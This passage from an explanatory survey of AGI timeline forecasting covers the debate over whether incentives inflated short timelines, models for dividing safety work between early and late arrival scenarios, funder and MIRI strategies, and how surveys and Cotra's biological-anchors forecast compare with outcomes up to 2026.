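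Taylor's comparison with Madoff works for the harm but not for the evidence. Investigators could establish that Madoff's money was missing without knowing what he was thinking, but nobody in 2019 could examine an AGI forecast and establish that it was twenty years too early. One of her other examples has a similar problem. She called the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in nuclear missiles, a lie by the US Air Force, but a commenter pointed out that the source she linked described mistaken intelligence and politicians who used it.

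Alexander agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic about AI. But most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits, and few people on LessWrong had based their timelines on industry predictions. If executives are biased towards early AGI, their predictions are weak evidence, but their bias doesn't show that AGI will come late. He also thought someone could have written an equally convincing essay about bias towards long timelines. Evidence that people could find whether or not a claim is true should not change anyone's mind about it.

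Taylor said she had never argued that the truth must be the opposite of whatever business believed. She did not think she could have written the opposite essay without lying. She added that a court does not refuse to hear a case because somebody could have brought a different one. She accepted that there was also pressure towards mainstream opinions, including fairly long timelines, and said that people could model that pressure along with the others.

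The exchange with Marcus was her weakest evidence. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning professor whose tweet she had quoted, wrote that he liked the post but that she had quoted him slightly out of context. He agreed with Marcus about the limits of deep learning and was considerably more sceptical than him about AGI arriving soon. LeCun, another of the critics, regularly told the public that truly intelligent machines were very far off and that AlphaGo was not a step towards them. Other commenters thought the researchers were annoyed because Marcus seemed to claim credit for ideas that many of them already held.

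Taylor added a note about Lipton's reply. She also explained that she was saying the rules by which these researchers judged critics helped short timelines persist, not accusing the researchers of promoting such timelines. That is possible, but the rules can't be very effective at suppressing the view that AGI is distant if the people enforcing them state that view in public.

### Pressures in both directions

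Together, the commenters wrote much of the essay that Taylor said she could not have written. Many AI researchers remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after earlier promises failed, and feared another one. A long timeline sounded cautious and scientific. One commenter noted that a researcher could get most of the benefits of sounding important without having to discuss the dangers by saying that AGI was remote but ordinary AI would transform industry.

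Here are the main pressures that came up in the thread and elsewhere in the debate.

| Group | Reasons to name an early date | Reasons to name a late date |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies and project leaders | Investors and governments pay for results they expect to see soon | Broken promises could end the boom |
| University researchers | An important technology attracts grants and students | Hype damages their reputation with colleagues |
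| Safety organisations | Donors respond to an urgent danger | Claims that sound alarmist may lose them a hearing |
| Think tanks | A dangerous new technology makes their advice more valuable | They can sell advice about present-day AI without mentioning AGI |

Yudkowsky and Tegmark both described the fear of looking foolish or alarmist. Counting the pressures in each direction won't show which way estimates moved overall, because one strong pressure can outweigh several weak ones. The balance probably also differs between groups, since an executive raising money and a professor who lived through an AI winter have different things to lose.

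Money can also shift the dates the public hears without changing anyone's mind. Suppose five teams honestly expect to build AGI in 2030, 2040, 2050, 2070 and 2100, and investors fund the two with the earliest dates. The median for all five is 2050. If only the funded teams can afford to publicize their forecasts, the public hears a median of 2035, although nobody has lied or even been biased. AI Impacts had estimated that differences in who chooses to publish shift the published dates by about a decade or less.

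Inflation looks most likely among executives. In the survey that Taylor cited, 73% of them expected AGI within ten years, whereas the median researcher in the 2016 survey had given HLMI a 1% chance in that time. Different definitions and a different kind of question must explain some of the gap, but it is very large, and the people with the more direct commercial interest gave the earlier dates. The funders and forum writers in this debate mostly relied on researchers, however, so the gap is only weak evidence about their estimates.

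Taylor's belief that estimates were too short also depended on a technical judgement. She wrote that she would have published a very different post, or none, if she had thought the technical arguments for early AGI had merit. In the comments she discussed her own preliminary model, which assigned a 99% probability to the assumption that training a human-level AI would take over 10,000 times as many simulated lifetimes as AlphaZero had needed games of Go. One reader thought most of the disagreement came from this assumption and put the probability nearer 50%. Taylor defended her figure by arguing that planning and acting in the world over a month is much harder to learn than playing one game. Someone who accepted everything she said about funding and secrecy could still choose the lower probability and get a much earlier date.

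### Reasons that nobody can check

A MIRI employee, speaking for himself, defended some secrecy by comparing AGI with nuclear weapons. If a researcher expects AGI soon because two existing techniques would work well together, anyone who hears her reason may go and combine them. A physicist who openly explained in the 1930s why a bomb was possible would have run a similar risk. Another commenter pointed out that if the researcher can't even explain why the subject is dangerous, outsiders must either trust her or ignore her.

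A further reply suggested a compromise. Forecasters can publish their probabilities and state how much of each comes from arguments they won't share. Suppose that someone gives AGI a 50% chance within 20 years and says that 60% of the weight rests on private arguments and 40% on public ones, such as the history of other technologies. If the public arguments alone suggest 20%, the private ones must suggest 70%, because

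0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 70% = 50%.

These figures are invented, but a reader given such figures would know exactly what they were being asked to take on trust. A reader who didn't trust the forecaster could use the 20% figure instead. Another commenter suggested having someone both sides trusted review the private arguments. Either method would make bluffing harder, though neither would prove that the arguments were good.

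Some people didn't share their reasons because they were hard to write down, not because they were dangerous. One commenter agreed with Taylor that incentives shortened estimates, but he also did what she had complained about. He gave short timelines significant probability without explaining why, because his reasons were too complicated to write down. Karnofsky had a similar difficulty with his unrecorded conversations. Readers can't check these reasons either, but more time or money could fix that.

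Some of the reasons could evidently be made public. The introduction to *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* quotes Soares in 2021 giving AGI about an 85% chance by 2070 and offering to list his reasons. The first was that AI had plausibly advanced further since 1970 than it still had to go. At a constant pace, the remaining progress would take less than about fifty years. Most of Hanson's respondents would have rejected the premise, but they could at least have examined it. But Soares's reasons concerned a date almost fifty years away, so they don't show whether anyone at MIRI had secret grounds for expecting AGI within twenty years.

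### What would show inflation

Alexander suggested surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying. If many admitted to hiding doubts about early AGI, and few to hiding a belief in it, that would support Taylor. Comparing what the same people say in different settings would be better still. If a researcher wrote 2035 in a grant application and 2060 in an anonymous survey, using the same definition of AGI, the difference would measure the pressure to give short timelines. Investigators could also ask people again after they leave a company or a safety organisation. Estimates that lengthened after people stopped being paid would be suspicious, although people who have come to doubt early AGI may also be more likely to leave.

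Organisations with secret reasons for a forecast could write them down, give them to someone reliable and agree on a date for releasing them. By then the techniques involved would be public knowledge or would have failed, and readers could judge whether the reasons had justified the forecast.

The date AGI arrives would be a poor test, by itself, of whether incentives inflated a forecast, as it was for Karnofsky's ten percent. A forecaster who exaggerates to raise money may still turn out to be right by luck. It also matters whether someone is stating a belief or making a plan. A person may give AGI only a small chance of arriving within ten years and still devote most of their effort to preparing for that case, because that is when help would be most urgent. An outsider who saw only the plan could easily think they were exaggerating how soon AGI would arrive.

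### How people have judged the charge since

When LessWrong readers later reviewed the best posts of 2019, few of those who praised Taylor's post thought she had proved her case. One nominated it because it had helped them take the hypothesis seriously, though they called it not very rigorous. Another was glad to have permission to stop treating timelines as the central question. A critic who had argued against parts of the post at the time credited it with starting months of discussion about honest language. One reader preferred the comments to the post and recommended leaving the post out of the collection.

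Taylor corrected details such as the Lipton quotation but left her conclusion unchanged. The commenter in the thread who most clearly changed her mind had warned in 2019 that public enthusiasm for AI would crash. Six years later she wrote that she had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical effects and that its boosters, whatever their incentives, had been right that people underrated it, though she still thought some of them argued badly.

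Similar complaints have come back since 2025, usually aimed at methods and habits rather than at anyone's honesty. Ben Landau Taylor, in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argued against forecasting AI timelines, and a LessWrong commenter objected that he had arbitrarily put the burden of proof on one side. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that researchers who expect AGI soon are reluctant to spend time writing papers, and that the field has built its own channels for sharing results. This could make short timelines harder to check, even if nobody intends it, because the people who expect AGI soonest have the least patience for outside review. Some people who think the danger is near accuse effective altruists of the opposite, toning down their beliefs for strategic reasons.

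In 2025 a computational physicist examined the forecast behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The forecasters had published their code. One of its curves tracked the length of the tasks that AI could complete, starting at 15 minutes. The first doubling took 4.5 months, and each later one took 10% less time than the one before. An endless series of such doublings takes only

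4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months,

so the curve reached infinity before the end of 2029 whatever the starting length. A Reddit user changed the 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the full model still gave a median of 2035 for an AI that could outperform human programmers. The physicist thought the model was poor but praised the forecasters for being open to criticism, and one of them agreed to remove one of the arguments for the curve.

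## How far timelines should decide what people work on

Someone who thinks early AGI is unlikely can still have good reason to spend most of their time preparing for it. Whether they should depends on how much they could achieve if AGI came early and how much if it came late. Two researchers at FHI tried to work this out in 2014 and 2015 and gave different advice.

### Ord's case for building capacity first

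In July 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asked when an hour of work on threats to humanity's survival does the most good. His reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness, meaning that people know less now than they will later about which work is useful. A researcher who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may learn afterwards that the danger lay in a different part of AI, that policy mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway.

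Ord listed four reasons to start early:

- Course setting. If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, it wastes less effort the sooner someone notices.
- Self-improvement. People who get a degree or learn to manage their time early have more years in which to benefit.
- Growth. Recruits can bring in other recruits, and invested money earns a return.
- Serial depth. Some research has stages that have to follow one another, like the floors of a skyscraper, so extra people at the end can't make up for lost years. Ord was least sure of this one, because the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

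He thought it plausible that specific research done now was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much now. He therefore wanted the next decade to go mainly to building and steering the movement, and later decades to research on particular risks. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was credible, win academic respect or help with fundraising.

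This advice depends heavily on the date. Ord took the median years from the Müller and Bostrom survey, 2040 for all respondents and 2050 for the most-cited researchers, and concluded that most of the risk from AI was something like 25 to 35 years away. He also suggested that an hour of movement building could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later. If the movement grows by 15% a year, that takes

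log(100) ÷ log(1.15) ≈ 33 years,

which fits his window. If AGI arrives after 15 years, the same hour has produced only about eight (1.15¹⁵). Ord also expected growth to level off once a movement had reached the people most likely to join, so even 33 years may be too few.

The same survey also gave a 10% chance by 2022, and Ord's essay is of little use to anyone who wants to prepare for such early dates.

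### When the less likely case deserves more effort

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared safety work aimed at human-level AI arriving "soon", within 20 years, with work aimed at it arriving "later", in the 50 years after that. He accepted that AI was much more likely to arrive in the later period, but argued that only people already around can work on the early problem, while many others will have the chance to work on the later one.

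His model assumes that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred. In that case, each doubling of the total effort adds roughly the same chance of solving it. Going from 100 to 200 years of researchers' time helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so a single extra year is worth ten times as much in the smaller field. The value of an extra year aimed at one scenario is therefore proportional to

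probability of the scenario × relevance of today's work ÷ total work done before AI arrives.

Suppose that AGI has a 15% chance of arriving within 15 years and an 85% chance of arriving later. Suppose also that researchers will have done 1,000 years of work by the early date and 10,000 by the later one, and that today's work is equally relevant to both. The values of an extra year are then in proportion to

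early: 0.15 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00015

later: 0.85 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000085.

An extra year of work aimed at the early case is worth about 1.8 times as much in expectation as one aimed at the later case, even though the early case is less than a fifth as likely. This ratio depends on how much the field grows. The two years are worth the same if the later case gets 0.85 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 5.7 times as much work as the early one. If it gets only twice as much, a year aimed at the early case is worth about a third as much as one aimed at the later case.

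A large funder also has to account for how much its own funding adds to the work on each case. With the figures above, the first 765 years of work it pays for should all go to the early case, because only then does an extra year there become worth no more than one spent on the later case. After that, 15 of every further hundred years should go to the early case and 85 to the later one. A funder who can pay for 1,000 years of work should therefore aim 800 of them (80%) at the early case, even though it is less likely, but one who can pay for 5,000 should aim only 1,400 (28%) there.

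These numbers are invented, but Cotton-Barratt collected real guesses from researchers at FHI. Eight of them estimated the ratio of probabilities after a discussion, and there were five estimates for each of the other ratios.

| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon ÷ later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon ÷ later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work before AI arrives, later ÷ soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
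| Work done so far, later ÷ soon | 3 | 1 to 10 |

A ratio of 0.22 means that, if AI arrives within 70 years, it has about an 18% chance of arriving in the first 20. Multiplying the first three medians gives

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3,

so extra work on the early problem was about three times as valuable for its direct effect.

Cotton-Barratt's second model accounts for Ord's point about growth. It assumes that work attracts more work, so a 1% increase in the total today is still a 1% increase when AI arrives. A 1% increase adds the same chance of success whatever the size of the total, so a long wait no longer reduces the value of today's work. The comparison then depends on the probabilities and on how much work people have already done, since an extra year is a larger share of a smaller total. The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable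 as work on the earlier one.

He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models and cautiously concluded that people might be neglecting the early case. The guesses can't support a much stronger conclusion. In the first model, combining the lowest estimates gives a ratio of about 0.12, and combining the highest gives about 150. He pointed out that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the answer. His safer conclusion was that neither problem was thousands of times more valuable to work on than the other, so an unusually good opportunity in either could be worth taking.

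He also suspected that embarrassment kept people from preparing for the early case. Someone who spends twenty years preparing for an event with a 1% chance will probably not see it happen, and afterwards it may look as if it had always been impossible.

### What Open Philanthropy funded

When Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016, Karnofsky favoured work that would be useful in many scenarios over work that relied on precise predictions. He planned to support existing organisations, technical research, policy analysis, and fellowships that would help more people understand both AI and its risks.

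A year later his colleague Daniel Dewey, who ran the programme, described a test that depended more on dates. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, wrote that a major criterion for any project was whether it would be useful if AGI arrived within about 20 years. Open Philanthropy increasingly thought it could make the biggest difference in that case. He gave its estimate as a ten percent chance of transformative AI by 2036, so that the date would stay fixed when people repeated the forecast.

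Open Philanthropy gave its largest academic grants to Russell and his colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and to Bengio's group in Montreal. It also funded MIRI and FHI, and formed a partnership with OpenAI in which it took an active role as well as giving money. It held a workshop for academics and planned a fellowship for doctoral students.

Dewey thought that building an academic field, though slow, was among the best ways to prepare even for early AGI, because doctoral students already had many of the necessary skills and could start on alignment at once. If AGI took many decades, the field would have longer to grow. The stricter 20-year test therefore led to much the same grants as Karnofsky's earlier preference for work useful in many scenarios.

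Open Philanthropy found it harder to spend money on strategy, the study of how governments and companies should respond to advanced AI. Dewey said the organization was not sure how to build this field, because no academic subject already combined the necessary knowledge of AI, geopolitics and the history of technology. It made scattered, experimental grants while it looked for suitable people, and a better forecast of AI timelines would not have helped it find them.

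### Theory or existing methods

MIRI published its first research agenda, agent foundations, in 2014. It wanted a mathematical account of reasoning systems that are part of the world they reason about, and so have to reason about themselves too. Yudkowsky compared the situation to trying to reach the Moon before anyone had discovered Newton's mechanics. MIRI was in a hurry, even though this kind of theory seems better suited to long timelines, because it saw AGI as a likely cause of catastrophe and many of its staff were somewhat alarmed by how fast machine learning was progressing. It also argued, much as Ord did about serial depth, that researchers could not clear up some confusions until they had cleared up others. This was one of its reasons for working on the problem directly instead of trying to influence the wider field.

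MIRI (2016) announced that it would divide its time between this agenda and a second one on machine learning, led by Taylor, who later wrote *The AI Timelines Scam*. In 2017, MIRI's staff came to think early AGI was more likely. MIRI concluded that fewer important new groups would have time to appear, so its relationships with OpenAI and DeepMind mattered more. It also concluded that if AGI came early, it was more likely to resemble existing machine learning systems.

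The second conclusion gives a strong reason to work on aligning systems built from existing methods, as Christiano was doing at OpenAI. Researchers can test ideas on such systems now. Those ideas are most likely to be relevant if AGI comes early, when fewer people will have had time to help. In that case, in Cotton-Barratt's formula, today's work is highly relevant and the total amount of work is small.

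One example was a joint project by OpenAI and DeepMind in which a person rated an AI system's behaviours and the ratings guided what it learned next. Dewey was very optimistic about this research and connected it with Christiano's idea of "act-based" agents, which try to do what their user would want in the short term instead of pursuing a distant goal. Such work may lose some of its value if AGI comes much later and uses different methods. Karnofsky nevertheless included problems from Christiano's approach in a list of challenges he thought worth studying however long transformative AI took to arrive.

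MIRI reported in *2017 in Review* (2018) that it had reduced its focus on the machine learning agenda. In new, unpublished research, it was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments by which neural networks learn. MIRI wanted an alternative because it believed that an AGI built on principles like those of existing systems would be too opaque to align. That objection applies whether AGI arrives in ten years or fifty. Two researchers who agreed on the date could therefore have chosen different agendas because only one of them thought existing methods could be made safe.

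MIRI's new programme did not last. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He was unsure why it had failed. In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), MIRI said it expected to prioritise policy and communications over research.

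### Degrees, savings and careers

The advice to individuals changed from year to year, partly because the advisers had different dates in mind.

| Year | Adviser | Timeline assumed | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Ord | Most AI risk 25 to 35 years away | Build the movement and set its direction first, and leave most specialist research until later |
| 2015 | Cotton-Barratt | AI within 20 years unlikely but neglected | Do more work that assumes AI will come soon |
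| 2017 | Cotton-Barratt | Some chance of AI in each of four periods, from 0–10 years to over 60 | Spread the community's effort, with a main scenario for each project |
| 2017 | Dewey | More than a 10% chance by 2036 | Get doctoral students working on alignment now |
| 2018 | MIRI | Early AGI plausible, with much disagreement | Engineers should join soon, because "haste is essential" |

In a 2017 talk, Cotton-Barratt said that the best plan depends on how far away AI is. If it is less than 10 years away, anyone planning a computer science degree, a doctorate and then research is "too late", and it makes more sense to help people who already have influence. Ten to 25 years is long enough to build careers and academic fields. Over 25 to 60 years, many current leaders will retire and research methods may change several times, so solid foundations matter more than speed. For timelines beyond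 60 years, he favoured broad institutions that would help people deal with whatever problems they faced by then.

He thought most reasonable people he knew gave some probability to each period. He wanted the community to agree on how to divide its effort, and individuals to ask what was missing and what they were well placed to do. He also warned against improving the outcome in one scenario at the expense of another. For example, he thought that if people announced that AI would definitely arrive in five years and it took 25, nobody would listen when the danger was close.

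The choice between a doctorate and direct work shows how much the date can matter. Suppose that a doctorate takes five years and makes a researcher 1.5 times as productive afterwards. If AGI is *T* years away, studying first produces more work only when

1.5 × (*T* − 5) > *T*,

which requires *T* to be more than 15. But doctoral students do research too. If their five years of study are half as useful as full-time safety work, the condition becomes

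2.5 + 1.5 × (*T* − 5) > *T*,

and the doctorate pays off after ten years. This is why Dewey's plan to start students on alignment during their degrees made sense even for fairly short timelines. Both calculations count every year of work equally. If work is worth more when AGI comes early, as in Cotton-Barratt's first model, the case for starting at once is stronger. MIRI also offered a much shorter route, with grants for three months' study of machine learning.

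Donors faced a similar choice between saving and giving. Ord expected ordinary investments to earn a few percent a year after inflation, enough to buy twice as much labour in two or three decades. At 3%, a donor who waits 15 years has about 56% more money, but may have no time left to train anyone with it. Giving to a small field now can also help it grow faster than 3%, so Ord's argument for growth doesn't necessarily favour saving.

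Someone choosing between technical work and policy had more reason to ask what they were good at than whether AGI would take 20 years or 40. 80,000 Hours promoted both routes. Its June 2017 interview *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists* announced a detailed guide Brundage had put together on careers in AI policy and strategy, and *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* covered the technical route. Cotton-Barratt told his audience that most of them would never have the specialised skills for technical safety research and should not leave their jobs to attempt it, but that they could give money or help build institutions. Dewey wanted full-time strategy experts in place well before anyone needed them, so that governments and companies would not have to make plans in a last-minute panic.

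### Whether early scenarios still offer more leverage

People have continued to argue that they should concentrate on early scenarios because their work would have more effect there. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Broad Timelines* added to Cotton-Barratt's reasons, arguing that plans for the near future are easier to make because less will have changed, and that early AGI is riskier, so there is more danger to remove.

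Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, gives different answers for workers and funders. It compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. If the date is later, people have more time to gather money, train researchers and understand the problem, which were among Ord's reasons for building capacity first. Governments and other funders also have more time to notice the danger, which leaves less for the existing community to do.

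Forethought also estimated that a future without an AI takeover would be 30 to 50% more valuable if automation came by 2035 than if it came by 2027, mainly because a very early transition made it more likely that a few people would seize power. Suppose someone could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case. If the two dates are equally likely, and the future is 50% more valuable in the 2035 case, they should focus on the 2027 case only if they could reduce the risk there by more than 1.5 points.

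Forethought thought experienced researchers and policymakers might well meet this condition, because they could start at once. Funders probably could not, because new projects and staff take time to absorb large sums. Forethought concluded that efforts to prevent a takeover had the most leverage if AI was 2 to 10 years away, with direct workers focusing on the shorter end of that range and funders on the longer end. Efforts to improve the future in other ways did best if AI was at least ten years away, so two people with the same timelines could be right to prepare for different dates.

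### Choices that hold on any timeline

Others thought that what people worked on should not depend much on when advanced AI would arrive. Karnofsky's preference for work that was useful in many scenarios was an early version of this view. Cotton-Barratt disagreed in his 2017 talk because he thought people who looked only for generally good things to do would miss opportunities they could notice only by imagining a particular situation.

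The earlier example with a 15% chance of AGI within 15 years shows what a general-purpose project has to achieve. A year of work designed for the early case was worth 0.00015, and one designed for the later case 0.000085. If a general project keeps a fraction *f* of the specialist's value in both cases, it is worth

*f* × (0.00015 + 0.000085),

which is more than 0.00015 when *f* is above about 64%. Training capable researchers may well pass this test. A project that takes twenty years to produce anything doesn't, because it is worth nothing in the early case.

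In 2025 a campaigner for an indefinite pause on developing the most advanced AI restated the argument more strongly. The campaigner argued that a plan that has to change with every new forecast is too fragile, and that people should choose one that works on any timeline, such as campaigning for a pause. The campaigner had seen people drop projects that might not reach full effect until 2029 and look for faster but worse ones, as if work finished after the median forecast date had no value.

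That is a mistake, since AGI is as likely to arrive after the median date as before it, but Cotton-Barratt's method already avoids it by counting both early and late cases. The case for a pause also depends partly on dates, because someone confident that dangerous AI was a century away would have little reason to demand a pause now. Another forum user replied to the campaigner that forecasts had also helped persuade people in government who did not yet expect powerful AI soon.

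The choices that depended on timelines were those that took many years to produce results. A five-year degree was one, and Forethought gives two more examples: outreach to school students, and support for junior politicians who might later reach higher office. Even for these choices, only some changes in a forecast matter. A student who shortens their AGI timeline from 40 years to 30 should make the same choice about a doctorate. If they shorten it from 15 years to eight, the doctorate is no longer worthwhile, even if they work on alignment while they study.

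## How the estimates compare with what happened after 2019

Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. No single outcome can show that he was right or wrong, but it can favour one forecaster over another. Suppose one forecaster gave 10% and another 40%, and a reader trusted them equally at first. If transformative AI arrives by 2036, the odds shift four to one towards the second forecaster (40 ÷ 10), and the reader would still give the first a 20% chance of having had the better number. If it doesn't arrive, the odds shift only 1.5 to one towards the first (90 ÷ 60), and the reader would still give the second a 40% chance.

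Many forecasts together are a far better test than a single one. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of twenty unrelated events should see about two of them happen. The chance of six or more is about 1%, so six would be strong evidence that the probabilities were too low. If the events were related, six would be weaker evidence, because one advance could bring about several at once.

### The estimates as they stand

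| Source | Milestone | Estimate | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | HLMI: most professions, as well as a typical person | 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040, 90% by 2075 | The 10% date has passed without it |
| Karnofsky, 2016 | Transformative AI | At least 10% by 2036 | Ten years left |
| Survey of 2016 | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | 10% by 2025, 50% by 2061 | The 10% date has passed without it |
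| Survey of 2016 | Every occupation | 10% by 2036, 50% by 2138 | Not yet due |
| MIRI, 2017 | AGI | "Medium-to-high probability" of none by 2035 | No number to score |
| Hanson, 2012–17 | Human-level AI that people design | Probably at least a century | Could fail in any year, can't succeed before 2112 |
| Christiano | Smooth progress in well-funded fields | No date attached | Depends on the measure |

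No machine can do most professions, including the physical ones, as well as a typical person, so HLMI has not arrived under either definition. This is weak evidence that the forecasts were good, because almost everyone expected HLMI to take longer. Linear interpolation of the Müller and Bostrom figures gives about a 19% chance of HLMI by 2026, and the same method gives about 11% for the 2016 survey.

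### The milestones of 2016

Grace and colleagues also asked their respondents about 32 narrower milestones. The combined forecasts gave 20 of them at least a 50% chance of happening within ten years, by mid-2026. If those forecasts were well calibrated, at least ten of the 20 should have happened by now.

Counting the milestones achieved is hard, because few had a designated judge. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) repeated the survey in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and kept all 32 tasks, whether or not they would have judged them achieved. The verdicts below come from comparing public results with the wording of six milestones, and another judge could score some of those milestones differently.

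| Milestone | Even chance by | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Start of 2020 | Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019, outside the tournament | About on time |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | Start of 2022 | Robots could not do this in 2022 | Late |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time | Mid-2022 | AlphaStar reached the top league in 2019 but did not show that it could beat the very best this often | Not shown |
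| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Language models did this for many major languages by 2023 | On time or slightly early |
| Write a history essay that earns high marks at school | 2026 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do this by 2023 | About three years early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 in 2025 | About 25 years early |

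Respondents got the order wrong as well as some of the dates. They expected a robot to fold laundry four years before a program could write a good school essay, but the essay came first. The milestones that machines reached early involve text or formal reasoning, and the clearest late one involves handling objects.

The wording of some milestones makes them hard to judge even when they look easy. The essay had to pass plagiarism detectors, which in 2016 meant software that looked for copied text. A language model writes new sentences, so it usually passes, but a judge who also counted later tools for detecting machine-written text would be less sure. Another milestone, expected in 2024, was to write short, readable code for a sorting method such as quicksort, given only a specification and some examples of lists being sorted. Language models write such code easily, but they were trained on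 many copies of it, and the question was not written with such training in mind.

The Putnam result, which the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), calls for more caution. The model worked on the 2024 contest problems with far more computing than a normal run would use, and it did not sit the exam alongside the students. Even if the true date is a year or two later, a forecast of 2050 was much too late.

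Language models reached the essay, translation and coding milestones, so these are closer to one success than to three. This limits what anyone can conclude from the total. A forecaster who did not foresee the rise of language models would be wrong about all three tasks, and one who overestimated robots would be wrong about all the physical tasks.

The next forecasts to reach their dates are about jobs, with an even chance of automating truck driving by 2027 and retail sales by 2031. Driverless trucks began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston in 2025, but the truck-driving forecast requires them to drive any route better and more cheaply than a person, which is considerably harder.

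### Ten years of asking researchers

Grace has led the survey of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. A separate team ran the 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress*.

| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | not comparable | 2060 | not asked |
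| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | not reported | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2019 team used an easier milestone, in which machines do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They also asked the original question again to people who had answered in 2016, and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. The combined date for HLMI among these 49 moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the change could easily be chance, but there is no sign that AlphaZero or GPT-2 had made them expect HLMI sooner.

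The forecast date had still hardly changed by 2022. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) described the timeline as about eight years shorter, because the forecast wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. Six of those eight years had passed since the earlier forecast, so the date moved only from 2061 to 2059, and later corrections to the data made it 2060.

Researchers' estimate of when human-level AI would arrive moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that period. The 2023 survey also covered six publication venues instead of two, but its organisers found that this made no notable difference to the answers. The size of the change is odd because GPT-3 had been public for two years by the 2022 survey and had already shown what larger language models could do. Either specialists learned much more from GPT-4 than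 from GPT-3, or many of them changed their minds because the people around them did. The surveys don't show which explanation is right.

Researchers answered the fourth survey in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580. The forecast date for HLMI moved another five years earlier, to 2042. The organisers think that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to at the venues AI Impacts drew its sample from. The survey also predates the systems of 2025 and 2026, so it doesn't measure how researchers reacted to them.

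The wording of the questions still affects the forecasts, though less than it used to. Respondents still expect machines to be able to do every occupation 56 years later than every task. In 2023, people who were asked for a year gave HLMI an even chance within 17 years, while the answers of those who were asked for probabilities implied 34. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year revision between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. But even 34 years is shorter than the combined estimate of 37 years in the 2022 survey, so wording does not explain the revision.

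The 10% dates moved much less than the median dates. The 10% date for HLMI was 2025 in the 2016 survey and 2027 in the 2023 survey. For full automation, it moved from 2036 to 2037. A funder who used Karnofsky's ten percent threshold would have made the same decision with either survey's figures.

### Cotra's report and its revision

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors* (2020) was the most detailed attempt to replace Karnofsky's unrecorded conversations with a model readers could inspect. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, Cotra estimated how much computing power it might take to train a model that could do the hardest and most consequential tasks people do. She then asked when a leading company or government could afford that much, as algorithms improved, computing became cheaper and budgets grew.

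Each factor can be counted in powers of ten. Roughly,

years to wait = powers of ten still missing ÷ powers of ten gained per year.

Suppose that the training run needs 10³⁴ operations with the methods of 2020, and that the largest affordable run in 2020 is 10²⁴. Ten powers of ten are missing. If cheaper computing and better algorithms each contribute 0.12 a year and growing budgets contribute 0.1, the wait is

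10 ÷ (0.12 + 0.12 + 0.1) ≈ 29 years,

which gives 2049. If budgets double every year instead, they contribute 0.3 and the date moves to the late 2030s. These inputs are invented, but they show why a model of this kind reacts strongly to an investment boom.

The weakest input was the amount of computing needed, which Cotra bounded using biology. A human brain performs something like 10²⁴ operations between birth and adulthood, and evolution may have needed about 10⁴¹ across all the nervous systems that ever lived. She spread her probability over this range and got a median of about 2050, with roughly a 15% chance by 2036. AI Impacts had the same problem in 2015, when its dates shifted by decades depending on the estimate of the brain's computing power.

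In August 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Cotra moved her median estimate for transformative AI to about 2040 and more than doubled her probability that it would arrive by 2036, to about 35%. One reason was that she now thought less capable AI might be enough. If AI could automate AI research, it could then help develop the remaining capabilities.

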